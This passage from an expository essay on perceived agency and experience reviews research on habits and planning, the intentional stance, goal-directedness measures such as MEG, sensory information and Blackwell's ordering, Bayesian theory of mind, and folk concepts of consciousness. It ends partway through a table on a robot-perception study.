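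*Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2016) tested whether ordinary people take this distinction into account. In one experiment, 264 people watched a commuter take the shorter of two routes either two or eight times. A new shortcut then opened, and 94% of those who had seen two trips predicted that the commuter would take it, compared with 86% of those who had seen eight. When participants learned that the commuter had kept to the old route, 43% of the two-trip group and 57% of the eight-trip group attributed this to habit or routine.

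In two follow-ups, people estimated how likely a commuter was to stick to the old route after 5 to 100 days. When the instructions mentioned habits, estimates from 51 people generally rose with the number of days (an average rank correlation of 0.57), though they leveled off at about even odds. When the instructions didn't mention habits, the correlation among 33 people was 0.06, which is indistinguishable from zero. People apparently assume that a commuter is planning unless something makes them think of habit.

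Participants thought of habit more readily in a story about a new employee. A colleague warns the employee that an office doorknob gets stuck when turned counterclockwise. Participants predicted which way the employee would turn it, from 0 (definitely counterclockwise) to 100 (definitely clockwise). The average prediction was 83 if the knobs in the employee's home turned clockwise and 41 if they turned counterclockwise. In a later experiment, the average prediction for an employee with the counterclockwise habit was 33 if the employee acted immediately and 64 if the employee hesitated first. Participants also expected more mistakes from a distracted employee. People do rely more on habit when they act immediately or are distracted, so participants had a fairly good theory of when others stop planning.

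Gershman and colleagues also asked about blame. In this version, the employee turns the knob the wrong way and traps a co-worker for the day. Participants blamed the employee less if the mistake matched a habit from home (48 out of 100, compared with 69). In the Mind Survey, judgments about punishment closely followed perceived agency, so this could be evidence that people see less agency in habitual behavior.

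But it is weak evidence, because people mostly weren't comparing habit with planning. When asked to explain a mistake that didn't match the employee's habit, 27 of 41 people called it an accident and only five thought the employee wanted to trap the co-worker. The extra blame may therefore be for carelessness. Hesitating before the mistake, which should suggest more thought, had no detectable effect on blame. Blame rose from 39 to 49 when the employee was free of distractions, perhaps because a focused employee could have thought about the knob. That explanation would fit a definition of agency based on how much a person can plan.

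### Good plans and good luck

Thinking hard doesn't guarantee a good plan, and people can succeed without planning. In *Plans or Outcomes*, Kryven, Ullman and colleagues (2021) had people rate the intelligence of agents searching a maze for a hidden goal. Because luck affects how long the search takes, a foolish search can be faster than a sensible one. The researchers scored each agent's planning by how close its actions came to those of an ideal planner, and its outcome by how well it had done by the time it reached the goal.

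Across three experiments, participants judged agents by both planning and outcome, and they still used planning when they did not see the outcome. The weight people gave to each was related to their capacity for cognitive reflection. Kryven and colleagues suggest that people judge plans when they have enough context and mental resources, and otherwise rely on outcomes.

This is closer to judging agency than spotting a daydream is, since planning was one of the capacities on the Agency factor. But the planning score measured the quality of a plan, and an agent could score perfectly with very little computation. These participants rewarded acting sensibly given a goal, which the rival view of agency also emphasizes.

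### The intentional stance

The rival view owes much to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who described three strategies for predicting what something will do. For a chess computer, the physical stance means working out what the electricity in its circuits will do. The design stance means assuming it will do what its makers built it to do. The **intentional stance** means treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. A player assumes that the computer wants to win and knows where the pieces are, and so predicts that it will probably make a strong move. This is the only practical strategy for most people who play against it.

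For Dennett, it makes sense to attribute beliefs and desires to something when doing so helps predict its behavior. A falling stone fails this test because saying that it wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, whereas Newton's laws do. The test doesn't require a large memory or a long search, so a simple mechanism can pass if attributing goals to it is a good way to predict what it does.

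Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this into a calculation. A device is something whose description is a set of responses to inputs, and an agent is something whose description is a goal that it pursues. An observer who starts out thinking that the two are equally likely uses Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{agent}\mid \text{behavior}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

*M*_g is the probability of the behavior averaged over possible goals, and *M*_d is its probability averaged over possible sets of responses.

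Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four colored balloons. The candidate agents each head for one balloon, with occasional mistakes. The candidate devices choose each move based on their last move and what is in front of them. These combine into 24 situations, and with four possible moves, there are about 280 trillion ways to assign one move to each situation. In the table, each score is the negative natural logarithm of the behavior's probability, so a lower score means a better explanation.

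| Behavior | Score as a device | Score as an agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Going straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Taking 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Running in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Turning at each wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, with probability 0.92 |

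These results mostly agree with common sense, but the probability measures confidence that something is an agent, not how much agency it has. The odds in favor of an agent are about 940 to 1 for the triangle that goes straight to a balloon and nearly 100,000 to 1 for the one that takes a poor route. The odds are higher for the poor route partly because it is longer and so provides more evidence.

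The answer also depends on which agents the observer can imagine. In another test, the triangle headed for one balloon and then changed course for another. If agents could not change goals, the device explanation scored 64.49 and the agent explanation 92.14, where lower is better. Allowing changes of goal lowered the agent score to 30.30, making the agent explanation much better than the device explanation.

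Orseau and colleagues also discuss the policy network of AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go. Used alone, the network plays at a high level by reacting to the current position, without searching through future moves. Describing it as a device takes a huge list of numbers, while describing its goal takes a few words, so there is a strong reason to take the intentional stance towards it despite the lack of search.

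### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, developed a measure that comes in degrees. Their starting point is also Dennett's: a target is goal-directed to the extent that assuming it has a goal helps to predict its choices. The measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, is

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi'\in\Pi_U}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi'(D\mid \mathrm{Pa}_D)-\log\frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right]$$

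Here π is the target's actual policy and *U* is the goal, expressed as a score for each result. *D* is a decision, Pa_*D* is what that decision can depend on, and |dom(*D*)| is the number of options. The set Π_*U* contains, for every level of success at the goal from the worst possible to the best, the most random policy that achieves that level. Using the most random policy avoids assuming anything about the target beyond how well it does. The formula measures how much better the best-predicting policy in this set predicts the target's choices than random guessing does.

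MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right and goes toward it 80% of the time. Suppose getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it is worth −1. The model policies go toward the cheese with probability proportional to e^β and away from it with probability proportional to e^−β, where β can take any value. The best prediction has these in a ratio of 80 to 20, so e^2β = 4 and β = ln 2, about 0.69. Using base-2 logarithms to get an answer in bits, the average log probability of the mouse's choices is

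$$0.8\log_2 0.8 + 0.2\log_2 0.2 = -0.72$$

Random guessing gives log₂ 0.5 = −1, so the mouse's goal-directedness is −0.72 − (−1) = 0.28 bits. MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, which give 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 1 bit, the maximum for one choice between two options.

The same calculation works for the maze creatures, with food as the goal. The blind and forgetful creatures get zero. The remembering and planning creatures both turn correctly 95% of the time, so both get 0.71 bits. Their scores match because MEG depends only on their choices, and planning makes no difference to those choices here.

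A creature that turns the wrong way 95% of the time also gets 0.71 bits, because its choices are just as predictable from the location of the food. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could make the score negative when a target does worse than chance. Choosing which goals to consider is also a problem. A creature that always turns left gets zero bits for the goal of finding food, since the food is equally often on the right, but a full bit for the goal of turning left. Any fully predictable behavior gets the maximum score if the goal can be the behavior itself, so MEG is informative only for goals that concern something else.

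MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in a small grid world where an agent has to reach a goal without falling off a cliff, while wind sometimes blows it off course. Measured goal-directedness fell toward zero as the agent made more random moves. It also fell when the researchers enlarged the goal area, although the agent still acted optimally. Reaching an easy goal is weak evidence of trying to reach it, because many other behaviors would reach it too. An observer who reasons like this would see little agency in someone whose goals are easy to reach.

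### Goals for everything

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) studies which systems we can consistently describe as pursuing a goal given their beliefs. It represents a system's behavior by what the system would do after any sequence of inputs, then posits an environment the system might believe it is in and an event it might be trying to bring about. The description fits if the system's behavior gives that event the highest possible probability in that environment. Even a stone can be described as having a goal in this sense, if we choose the goal carefully enough.

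They prove that every system fits at least one such description. Some descriptions are trivial, such as one in which the event will happen whatever the target does, so all behavior is equally good. But a deterministic system also has a description that only its own behavior fits, in which it believes it will lose all chance of success the moment it does anything different. Even a stone rolling downhill can be described this way.

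McGregor and colleagues see this as a challenge for Orseau and colleagues' approach, because it means that an observer can't recognize agents by a special kind of behavior. The challenge is serious, but an observer can meet it by giving less weight to goals with long descriptions, since "do exactly what this stone does" takes at least as long to describe in full as the stone's behavior. MEG deals with the same problem by excluding the target's own actions from its goals. Both solutions require the observer to add a restriction that doesn't come from the behavior itself. McGregor and colleagues agree that explaining a real agent by such a contrived belief would rarely be useful, and say that their framework does not yet show which descriptions are better.

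Descriptions of this kind also leave out thinking. McGregor and colleagues note that a person can believe that a jar contains seven biscuits without believing that the square of the number of biscuits is 49, although both beliefs describe the same situation. Getting from one belief to the other takes computation. They suggest that a theory would have to include this computation to explain an agent's errors and delays. People used such delays as evidence when they judged Alex.

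*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) sets a stricter test that looks inside the system. The system's internal states must work as beliefs about hidden facts in a POMDP, and it must act optimally given those beliefs and a goal. This brings the goal-based view closer to the complexity view, because the system must now contain something that represents the world. How much it must represent depends on the problem and may be very little.

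### Agency relative to a frame

These choices of goals and candidates are part of a more general pattern. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that nobody can measure a system's agency without first making commitments that the system itself doesn't settle. They call these commitments a reference frame. Their argument starts from four conditions that philosophers and biologists have proposed for agency, and holds that each one depends on the frame:

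- **A boundary.** An agent must be separate from its surroundings, but the physicist Niels Bohr pointed out that a stick in someone's hand can count as part of the person or part of the world.
- **Being the source of its actions.** A bird flaps its own wings, while a wrecking ball knocks over a wall. Formal methods for finding the source of an action give different answers depending on which variables someone includes in the causal model.
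- **A goal.** A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° could have the goal of setting it to 20°. Some further principle has to rule out goals like this as meaningless.
- **Adaptation.** A rule that turns the heat on when it is cold responds to its input, so it seems adaptive. But the rule itself never changes, so in another sense it isn't.

Abel and colleagues make a philosophical argument and leave a formal definition of frames and a proof for later work. They argue convincingly that a frame is necessary, but less convincingly that the choice of frame is arbitrary. Some frames lead to much better predictions than others, and they themselves suggest that Dennett's idea of usefulness could become a principle for choosing among frames.

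Hallgren notes that scientists frame bacteria in different ways, as they do slime molds. Evolutionary biologists can model a colony that resists antibiotics using very simple agents that copy whatever works, while a behavioral economist might model each agent as reasoning about the others.

A definition of perceived agency can allow for such differences, but researchers must identify an observer's frame before looking at the observer's ratings. Otherwise they could explain any rating by choosing a suitable frame afterward.

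### A thermostat, a chess program and a commuter

The table applies the two views to three targets, on the assumption that the thermostat has one right setting at each moment and that the chess program always finds the single best move.

| Target | Planning cost | Goal-directedness (MEG) |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | None | 1 bit per decision |
| Chess program looking four moves ahead | 2,449 to 1.5 million lines per move | About 5.1 bits per move |
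| Commuter following a habit | Almost none on this trip | Depends on the goal |

Orseau and colleagues, following Dennett, treat the thermostat as a borderline case between device and agent, because "if it's too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple descriptions. MEG, by contrast, gives the thermostat the highest possible score for a choice between two options, which is one bit per decision. At one decision a minute, the thermostat accumulates 1,440 bits in a day, while the chess program gets only about 205 bits for a game in which it makes 40 moves. MacDermott and colleagues interpret MEG as the amount of evidence for a goal, and a thermostat that is right 1,440 times in a row provides overwhelming evidence. But the total is implausible as a measure of perceived agency, since it would make the thermostat seven times as much of an agent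 as the chess program.

Dividing by the maximum possible score doesn't help, because both would get 100%. Measuring how much planning each one does separates them easily. It also separates the chess program from a purely reactive one that plays equally well, which the goal-based view doesn't. An observer who sees only the moves would have no reason to rate these two programs differently, but might see more agency in the one that searches after learning how they work or noticing that it pauses over difficult positions.

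The commuter who ignores the new shortcut is a problem for both views. If the goal is to get home, either route works, so the choice between them is no evidence of a goal. If the goal is to get home quickly, always taking the slower route scores 1 bit, or −1 in the version of MEG that gives negative scores for doing worse than chance. The trip also takes almost no planning. Yet people would surely see far more agency in the commuter than in the thermostat, because they know the commuter could stop and think. The Mind Survey asked what characters were *capable* of, so a definition should be based on what a target could plan, even when it doesn't.

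The most plausible definition therefore draws on both views. A target must have a goal that concerns more than its own output, which would exclude the tape recorder. How much agency it has then depends on the memory that guides its actions and how far ahead it can plan. The thermostat would have a little agency, and the chess program much more. But a chess program can look much further ahead in chess than most people. To rank the commuter above the program, the definition also has to count the range of things a target can plan, from an evening meal to a change of career.

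## Experience as access to sensory information

The forgetful creature in the maze has very little agency because it stores nothing and plans nothing, but unlike the blind creature, it can see the light. Under the proposed definition of experience, which is meant to capture this difference, a target has more experience when its observation function provides more information about the world.

"More information" could mean that the target has more senses, that its senses reveal more about the world, or that it takes in more of what they reveal. A person asleep in front of a television, for example, has working ears, and the sound reaching them carries plenty of information, but the person takes in hardly any of it.

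### Why counting senses is not enough

If a bell rings on the same side as the light, a creature that sees and hears learns no more about the food than one that only sees.

*Visibility-Inspired Models of Touch Sensors for Navigation* (2022) makes this precise with a way of comparing robot sensors. A sensor is a function that maps each state a robot could be in to an observation. States that produce the same observation form a group, and two sensors are equivalent if they divide the states into the same groups. A creature that hears the bell and a creature that sees the light both separate "food on the left" from "food on the right", so their sensors are equivalent. This definition of experience leaves out any difference between how hearing and seeing feel.

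A second sense can also be worth more combined with the first than alone. In an exercise from *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), one signal measures an unknown quantity plus an unknown bias, and another measures only the bias. The second signal alone gives no evidence about the quantity, but it helps correct the first. In the maze, suppose the light is on the same side as the food on half the days and on the opposite side on the others, and a high or low tone indicates which kind of day it is. A creature that can only see or only hear has to guess where the food is, but one with both senses always knows.

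Other people can also provide information that a target's own senses miss, as Sam's friend does in the popcorn example from Gurney and Marsella. In terms of information, a friend who is wrong 10% of the time is like a sensor with the same error rate.

### Calculating the information in bits

We can measure sensory access as the mutual information between the state of the world and the signal that reaches the target, which is how much the signal reduces uncertainty about that state.

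In the maze, the state is the side with the food. The two sides are equally likely, so the uncertainty before any signal is one bit. The blind creature receives the same signal in both cases, so its uncertainty stays at one bit and it gains 1 − 1 = 0 bits of information. The forgetful and remembering creatures see where the light is, which leaves no uncertainty, so each gains 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

Now suppose a creature has a poor eye that reports the wrong side 10% of the time. After a report of "left", the food is on the left with probability 0.9 and on the right with probability 0.1. The remaining uncertainty is

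$$0.1\log_2\frac{1}{0.1} + 0.9\log_2\frac{1}{0.9} = 0.332 + 0.137 = 0.469$$

The poor eye therefore delivers 1 − 0.469 = 0.53 bits. MacKay (2003) gets the same figure in *Introduction to Information Theory* for a disk drive that flips one bit in ten. As with Shannon's noisy line, the fraction of information lost is much larger than the error rate.

Each additional look adds less information than the last. If the errors are independent, two looks with the poor eye deliver 0.74 bits and three deliver 0.86. A creature that goes with the majority of three looks is wrong about 3% of the time. The same figures apply to a creature that uses three equally poor senses once each, so three senses can deliver less information than one good eye.

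Only a creature with a memory can combine observations made at different times. If we measured the information that a target gathers over a minute, its memory would therefore affect its experience score as well as its agency score. To keep the two scores separate, we have to measure the information that arrives at a single moment, so the forgetful creature gets the same experience score as the remembering one.

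Access can also depend on what the target does. A creature that has to turn its head to see a light gets no information about the light if it never turns. The definition is more plausible if we count what the creature could see by turning, because people usually judge what a being can sense rather than where it is looking.

### Which worlds are thought likely

Like statistical complexity, mutual information depends on how probable each state of the world is, so the same eye can deliver different amounts of information in different environments. If the food is on the left nine times out of ten, a perfect eye delivers 0.47 bits and the poor eye 0.21. If the food is always on the left, both deliver 0 bits.

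As before, the remedy is to measure the most information a sensor could deliver under any set of probabilities, which engineers call its **capacity**. The perfect eye's capacity is one bit and the poor eye's is 0.53 bits, regardless of where the food usually is.

However, capacity does not depend on how often the detected events happen. A perfect smoke alarm in a building that has a fire one day in a thousand delivers about 0.011 bits a day, because its silence on most days is expected. Its capacity is one bit a day, the same as that of a device that reports a new coin flip every morning.

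The observer also has to decide which states to include. Someone who has never heard of ultrasound will model a bat using states that don't differ in ultrasound, so in that model the bat's hearing adds nothing beyond ordinary hearing. This is reasonable for perceived experience, since an observer can't credit a target with a sense the observer doesn't know about. But two people who agree on how well a bat senses its surroundings could still calculate different amounts of perceived experience because one has a more detailed picture of those surroundings.

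### When one sensor is better for every task

Some sensors are better than others regardless of the probabilities. In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), the statistician David Blackwell worked out when this is so. He used "experiment" to mean anything whose outcome depends on which of several possibilities is true, so looking at the light is an experiment. One experiment is more informative than another if a decision maker could use the first to achieve any result the second allows, whatever actions are available and however bad each mistake is.

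It would be impossible to check this task by task, because there are infinitely many tasks. Blackwell's theorem replaces all of them with a single test. One sensor is at least as good as another for every task exactly when we could produce the second sensor's signals by adding noise to the first's. In symbols, there must be a set of probabilities λ such that, for every state *s* and every signal *o*₂,

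$$P_2(o_2\mid s) = \sum_{o_1} \lambda(o_2\mid o_1)\,P_1(o_1\mid s)$$

Here *P*₁ and *P*₂ are the two observation functions, and λ(*o*₂ | *o*₁) is the probability of replacing the first sensor's signal *o*₁ with *o*₂. The replacement can depend on the signal but not on the state, because whoever adds the noise sees only the signal. Statisticians call the second sensor a garbling of the first.

For example, take the eye that is wrong 10% of the time and reverse one report in eight at random. A wrong report now comes either from an error that we left alone or from a correct report that we reversed, with total probability

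$$0.1 \times \tfrac{7}{8} + 0.9 \times \tfrac{1}{8} = 0.2$$

This gives exactly the signals of an eye that is wrong 20% of the time. A creature with the better eye could therefore scramble its own signals and do whatever the creature with the worse eye would do, so it never has to do worse, in this maze or at any other task that depends on where the food is. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) uses this argument to prove the easy half of the theorem.

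One sensor can be better than another for every task only if the other is a garbling of it, and this is the harder half to prove. Blackwell proved it in 1951 for two possible states but did not know whether it was true in general. Sherman and Stein extended the result to sensors with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a new proof that does not require the number of outcomes to be finite.

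These results concern a single choice, but an animal makes many choices in sequence and can look again between them. *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (2015) applies Blackwell's ordering to the observation functions of two POMDPs to compare the best long-run outcomes an agent could get in each, which are intractable to calculate directly. The ordering is therefore also suitable for the agent models used here.

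If people judge experience by sensory access, and they think that one animal's senses are a garbled version of another's, they shouldn't rate the first animal's experience higher. This prediction holds however likely they think each state of the world is.

### Light and smell

Blackwell's ordering leaves many pairs unranked. Suppose the food in the maze is on the left or right and is fresh or spoiled, with all four combinations equally likely. One creature sees the light but can't smell, while another smells whether the food is fresh but can't tell which side it is on.

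| State of the world | Signal from the light | Signal from the smell |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh food on the left | Left | Fresh |
| Spoiled food on the left | Left | Spoiled |
| Fresh food on the right | Right | Fresh |
| Spoiled food on the right | Right | Spoiled |

Each creature gets one bit of information. The light is the same for fresh and spoiled food, so scrambling the light signal cannot turn it into the smell signal, and the reverse is also impossible. The creature that sees is better at finding the food, and the creature that smells is better at deciding whether to eat it.

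Roboticists organize noise-free sensors in this way. Zhang and Shell (2021) explain in *Lattices of sensors reconsidered when less information is preferred* that LaValle represents a sensor by how it divides up the possible states of the world. One sensor dominates another if it divides them more finely. A creature with both sight and smell can tell all four states apart, so it dominates each of the other two.

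Two sensors can be impossible to rank even when they report on the same thing. Suppose one creature sees the light perfectly but dozes through it on one run in four, and knows when it has missed it. The other creature always smells which side the food is on, but is wrong 10% of the time. The first gets 0.75 bits on average and the second gets 0.53, and the first would still get more if one side were likelier than the other. If both have to turn on every run, however, the creature with less information does better:

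- **Light:** right on the 75% of runs when it is awake, and on half of the rest by guessing, which makes 87.5%.
- **Smell:** right on 90% of runs.

Now suppose a correct turn scores 1, a wrong turn leads into a trap and scores −10, and either creature can stay still and score 0. The creature that sees will turn only when it has seen the light, so it averages 0.75 per run. The creature that smells would average 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 by turning, so it should never move, and it scores 0.

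Adding noise cannot turn either sensor into the other. The best possible report based on the light alone would be wrong 12.5% of the time. Adding noise to the smell could not make it as certain as the light is when the creature sees it.

A signal that carries more information about the state can therefore lead to worse decisions. In an example from Rauh and colleagues with three possible states and two signals, one signal carries 0.66 bits about the state and the other 0.31, but the best average payoff is 3/8 with the first signal and 1/2 with the second. Much of the first signal's information is about a state in which every action has a payoff of zero, so it doesn't help in choosing an action.

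This matters for any definition that gives each being a single number for experience. Dogs have a better sense of smell than people, and people see more colors, so neither's sensory information is a garbled version of the other's. To rank them, the observer has to weigh differences in smell against differences in color. With mutual information, the observer's probabilities determine these weights, so different probabilities can reverse the ranking. In the maze with fresh and spoiled food, an observer who thinks the food is fresh nine times out of ten assigns one bit to the creature that sees and 0.47 bits to the creature that smells. An observer who thinks the food is usually on the left, and spoiled half the time, assigns more to the creature that smells.

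Respondents in the Mind Survey could answer "both equally" for any pair of characters, but this differs from saying that the two are unranked. If two beings have equal experience, slightly improving the senses of one should break the tie, whereas it need not make any difference if they are unranked. Explaining a complete set of ratings therefore requires a measure like mutual information, while Blackwell's ordering identifies the comparisons that don't depend on how the observer weighs one sense against another.

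### Being in view and being taken in

So far, we have assumed that a target takes in every signal that reaches it. Models of how people understand one another often assume this too. In the food-truck model of Baker and colleagues, for instance, the student registers everything in their line of sight. Berke and Jara-Ettinger (2022) argue in *Integrating Experience into Bayesian Theory of Mind* that this assumption leaves out an important part of how people understand others. People's minds wander, and there is often more in view than anyone can process. An observer also rarely knows what someone else has experienced, and has to infer it from what they do.

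Their example is a trip to a supermarket that rearranged its aisles during the pandemic. A friend offers to get the vegetables and heads off in the wrong direction. From this you can infer that your friend hasn't been there since the change, and therefore probably doesn't know that the meat has moved or that there is a new fish counter.

Berke and Jara-Ettinger built a model of such inferences. The state of the world and the agent's position determine what the agent could experience. A separate variable determines whether the agent receives and processes it, which requires being awake and attentive with open eyes. The observer infers the agent's desire *D*, experience *E* and beliefs *B* from the agent's action *A* and the sequence of world states *W*:

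$$p(D,E,B\mid A,W)\;\propto\; p(A\mid D,B)\;p(B\mid E;W)\;p(E)\;p(D)$$

The first term on the right is the probability of the action given what the agent wants and believes. The second describes how beliefs follow from experience. If the agent experiences a state, it updates its beliefs to match that state; otherwise it keeps its old beliefs. The last two terms are the prior probabilities of each possible experience and desire.

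In the first experiment, participants watched short videos of a character called Alice in a room with four boxes and two objects. Alice knew where the objects were at the start. One or both objects then moved, up to two times, and Alice fell asleep at some point and missed what happened next. After waking up, Alice went to one box to get an object.

In one video, a truck moves down to another box, and then a teapot moves from the top left box to the bottom left one. Alice wakes up and goes to the top left box, which is now empty. Berke and Jara-Ettinger explain that this shows Alice was probably looking for the teapot and fell asleep before it moved. It doesn't show whether Alice saw the truck move. The next table gives the probabilities, assuming that Alice was equally likely to fall asleep in each of the three scenes and that the scenes lasted equally long.

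| Judgment | Model with experience | Statistical tracking |
|---|---|---|
| Alice wants the teapot | 100% | 100% |
| Alice fell asleep in the first scene | 50% | 33% |
| Alice fell asleep in the second scene | 50% | 33% |
| Alice fell asleep in the last scene | 0% | 33% |
| Alice thinks the teapot is in the top left box | 100% | 67% |
| Alice thinks the truck is where it started | 50% | 33% |

Berke and Jara-Ettinger tested statistical tracking as the alternative, which assumes that people track only how long each object spends in each box. The teapot was in the top left box for two of the three scenes, so this model gives a 67% chance that Alice thinks it is there, even though she has just gone there to get it.

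In the experiment, 120 participants from the United States each watched six of 18 videos. After each video, they judged which object Alice wanted, when she had fallen asleep and where she thought each object was. They expressed uncertainty about the last two by distributing ten clicks among the scenes or boxes. The model's predictions correlated with the average judgments at r = 0.99, compared with 0.78 for statistical tracking. The fit was about equally good for desires (0.99), experiences (0.98) and beliefs (0.99).

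In the second experiment, Alice was playing hide-and-seek with closed eyes. Participants learned that Alice was likely to peek in half of the games, and judged whether Alice had peeked and, if so, in which scene. This changes the prior *p*(*E*), so the same action can support a different conclusion. Suppose Alice goes to the top left box after the same movements as before, and a player who hasn't peeked picks a box at random. Then there is a 43% chance that Alice didn't peek, and the chance that Alice wants the teapot falls from 100% to 79%.

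In this experiment, 80 participants each watched five of 10 videos. The model correlated with their judgments at r = 0.95, compared with 0.80 for statistical tracking (a difference of 0.15, 95% CI 0.08 to 0.23). The model again did well on desires (0.97), experiences (0.93) and beliefs (0.96). Of the 115 people recruited, 29 failed the comprehension questions, compared with 5 of 128 in the first experiment, so participants may have found this task harder to understand.

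These correlations are high partly because of the study's design. Each video in the first experiment produced 13 judgments, eight of them about whether Alice thought a particular object was in a particular box. Many of those boxes had never held the object, so any sensible model would predict a probability near zero. The model's advantage over statistical tracking is better evidence for it than the correlations are. That advantage comes entirely from judgments of experience and belief in the first experiment, where both models made identical predictions about desires.

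These results support including uptake in the definition. When people know that someone was in a position to see an event, they don't automatically conclude that the person saw it, and they can work out from a single action which events the person missed. But the instructions told participants that Alice would fall asleep or might peek, so the experiments don't show how readily people would think of these explanations themselves.

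Berke and Jara-Ettinger describe several simplifications in their model. It treats experience as either on or off, while real people can be distracted or half asleep. It doesn't represent why someone missed something. For example, a history student who knows nothing about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency may have skipped that lecture out of boredom. It also leaves out Alice's awareness of having slept. Someone who wakes from a nap might suspect that the objects have moved, and a player who can peek only once would do best to wait until near the end.

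Mutual information can represent partial attention. A creature that misses the light on one run in four gets 0.75 bits, and one that misses it half the time gets 0.5. A security camera may receive millions of bits with every picture, but the measure can exclude it if "taking in" a signal means updating a belief and the observer doesn't think the camera has beliefs. Updating a belief is an easier condition to meet than the one for agency, which counted only memory that guides action. A person who is awake but unable to move can still update beliefs, and so gets the full score for experience.

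Sleep shouldn't lower the score much, because Alice is no less capable of seeing while asleep. As with the commuter who could have stopped to think, the measure should use what a target can take in when awake and paying attention. Uptake then matters most for lasting conditions, such as the persistent vegetative state of the man in the survey. People in this state may open their eyes without showing any awareness of what is in front of them. If the measure counted the man's senses, he could score the same as any other adult, even though he may take in almost nothing.

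"Experience" also has a narrower meaning in Berke and Jara-Ettinger's work than in the Mind Survey. They use it to mean taking in events, such as a truck moving from one box to another, while the survey used it to mean the capacity to feel, with hunger as the clearest example. Participants who worked out exactly which scenes Alice had missed did not judge whether she could feel anything. The model would make the same predictions for a robot that switched off its camera.

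## Hunger, pain and the other feelings that sensory access leaves out

An animal in a dark, silent box gets almost no information about the world, but it can still be hungry. In Gray and colleagues' Mind Survey, hunger, pain and joy all fell under the Experience factor. The survey didn't cover the senses, but in later surveys people often grouped seeing and hearing with remembering rather than with hunger and pain. Sensory access may therefore be a good definition of something other than perceived experience.

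### An all-seeing God

God is an even harder case because God is thought to know everything but not to feel hunger, pain, pleasure or embarrassment. Willard and McNamara describe this view as common across the Abrahamic religions, and God's low experience score in the Mind Survey fits it. Most of the survey's respondents were at least moderately religious, according to Medical Xpress' *Psychologists study perception of mind* (2007).

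Blackwell's ordering shows how serious this is. Anyone who knew the exact state of the world could work out what a baby would see and hear in that state, and reproduce the baby's signals. The baby's senses are therefore a garbled version of God's, so people who judged experience by sensory access would never rate the baby above God. Respondents did exactly that. (The survey didn't ask whether God perceives everything, so this assumes that most respondents held the usual view.)

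A defender could reply that God already knows everything, so no signal can reduce God's uncertainty, and the mutual information is zero. But then anyone's experience would shrink as they learned more, yet adults, who know far more than babies, scored highest on experience. The reply also requires giving up capacity as the measure, since a sensor's capacity doesn't depend on what its owner already expects.

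### Access and phenomenal consciousness

In 1995, the philosopher Ned Block distinguished two meanings of "consciousness". A mental state is **access-conscious** if its content is available for reasoning, speaking and guiding action. It is **phenomenally conscious** if there is something it is like to be in it, such as the way a toothache feels. In one of Block's examples, you are deep in conversation and suddenly realize that someone has been drilling outside for some time. Block suggests that you were phenomenally conscious of the noise all along, but became access-conscious of it only when you noticed it.

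Sensory access is much closer to access consciousness than to phenomenal consciousness, especially when we count only signals that the target takes in. The Experience dimension seems closer to phenomenal consciousness, and Heather Gray equated the two at a conference in 2007. If ordinary people also distinguish phenomenal from access consciousness, they should group seeing red with feeling pain, because philosophers usually count both as phenomenal. The sensory definition would then at least measure one kind of experience.

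Researchers cannot easily ask people about phenomenal consciousness directly because, as Reuter points out in *Experimental Philosophy of Consciousness*, everyday language has no word for it. Instead, they ask about particular states and see which ones people group together.

Knobe and Prinz (2008) asked people to rate sentences about a fictional firm, Acme Corporation, from 1 ("sounds weird") to 7 ("sounds natural"). A sentence about Acme intending to release a new product averaged 6.3, and one about it experiencing great joy averaged 3.7. Across ten sentences, those that attributed feelings had average ratings from 2.1 to 4.7, and the others from 5.2 to 6.6, according to figures that the philosophers Sytsma and Machery reproduce. In a further test, "Acme Corporation regrets its recent decision" averaged 6.1 and "Acme Corporation feels regret" averaged 2.8.

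This looks like another counterexample to the sensory definition, since a large company takes in huge amounts of information through its staff, cameras and sales records. Knobe and Prinz concluded that an entity's physical makeup matters to people when they attribute feelings to it, but much less when they attribute beliefs or intentions.

However, the two sentences about regret differ in more than the word "feels", since only one includes what the regret is about. Arico (2010) varied the feeling word and the reason separately, using McDonald's and a man called Donald. Participants read that one of them "is upset" or "is feeling upset", with or without "about the court's ruling". According to Reuter, adding "feeling" had no effect, while adding the court's ruling made the sentences sound much more natural. People still found it stranger to call McDonald's upset than to call Donald upset,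 but mainly when the sentence included no reason. Phelan, Arico and Nichols (2013) also questioned whether such sentences are about the company. When asked to replace the company's name with a pronoun, people tended to choose a plural one, as if the mental states belonged to its members, and they did this equally for feelings and intentions.

So the study of companies is weak evidence that people have a concept of phenomenal consciousness. It is also weaker evidence against sensory access than it seems, because participants judged how sentences sounded and may have been thinking of the companies' employees.

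### A robot that sees red

A robot avoids some of these problems because it has no members. In *Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience*, Sytsma and Machery (2009) argue that ordinary people don't have the philosophers' concept of subjective experience. They described either a simple robot or an ordinary undergraduate, both behaving the same way, picking out a red box or reacting to an electric shock. Participants rated whether the robot or the student saw red or felt pain, from 1 ("clearly no") to 7 ("clearly yes"). The table shows the average answers from 603 people, including 372 with training in philosophy.

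| Question | Non-philosophers | Philosophers |
|---|---|---|
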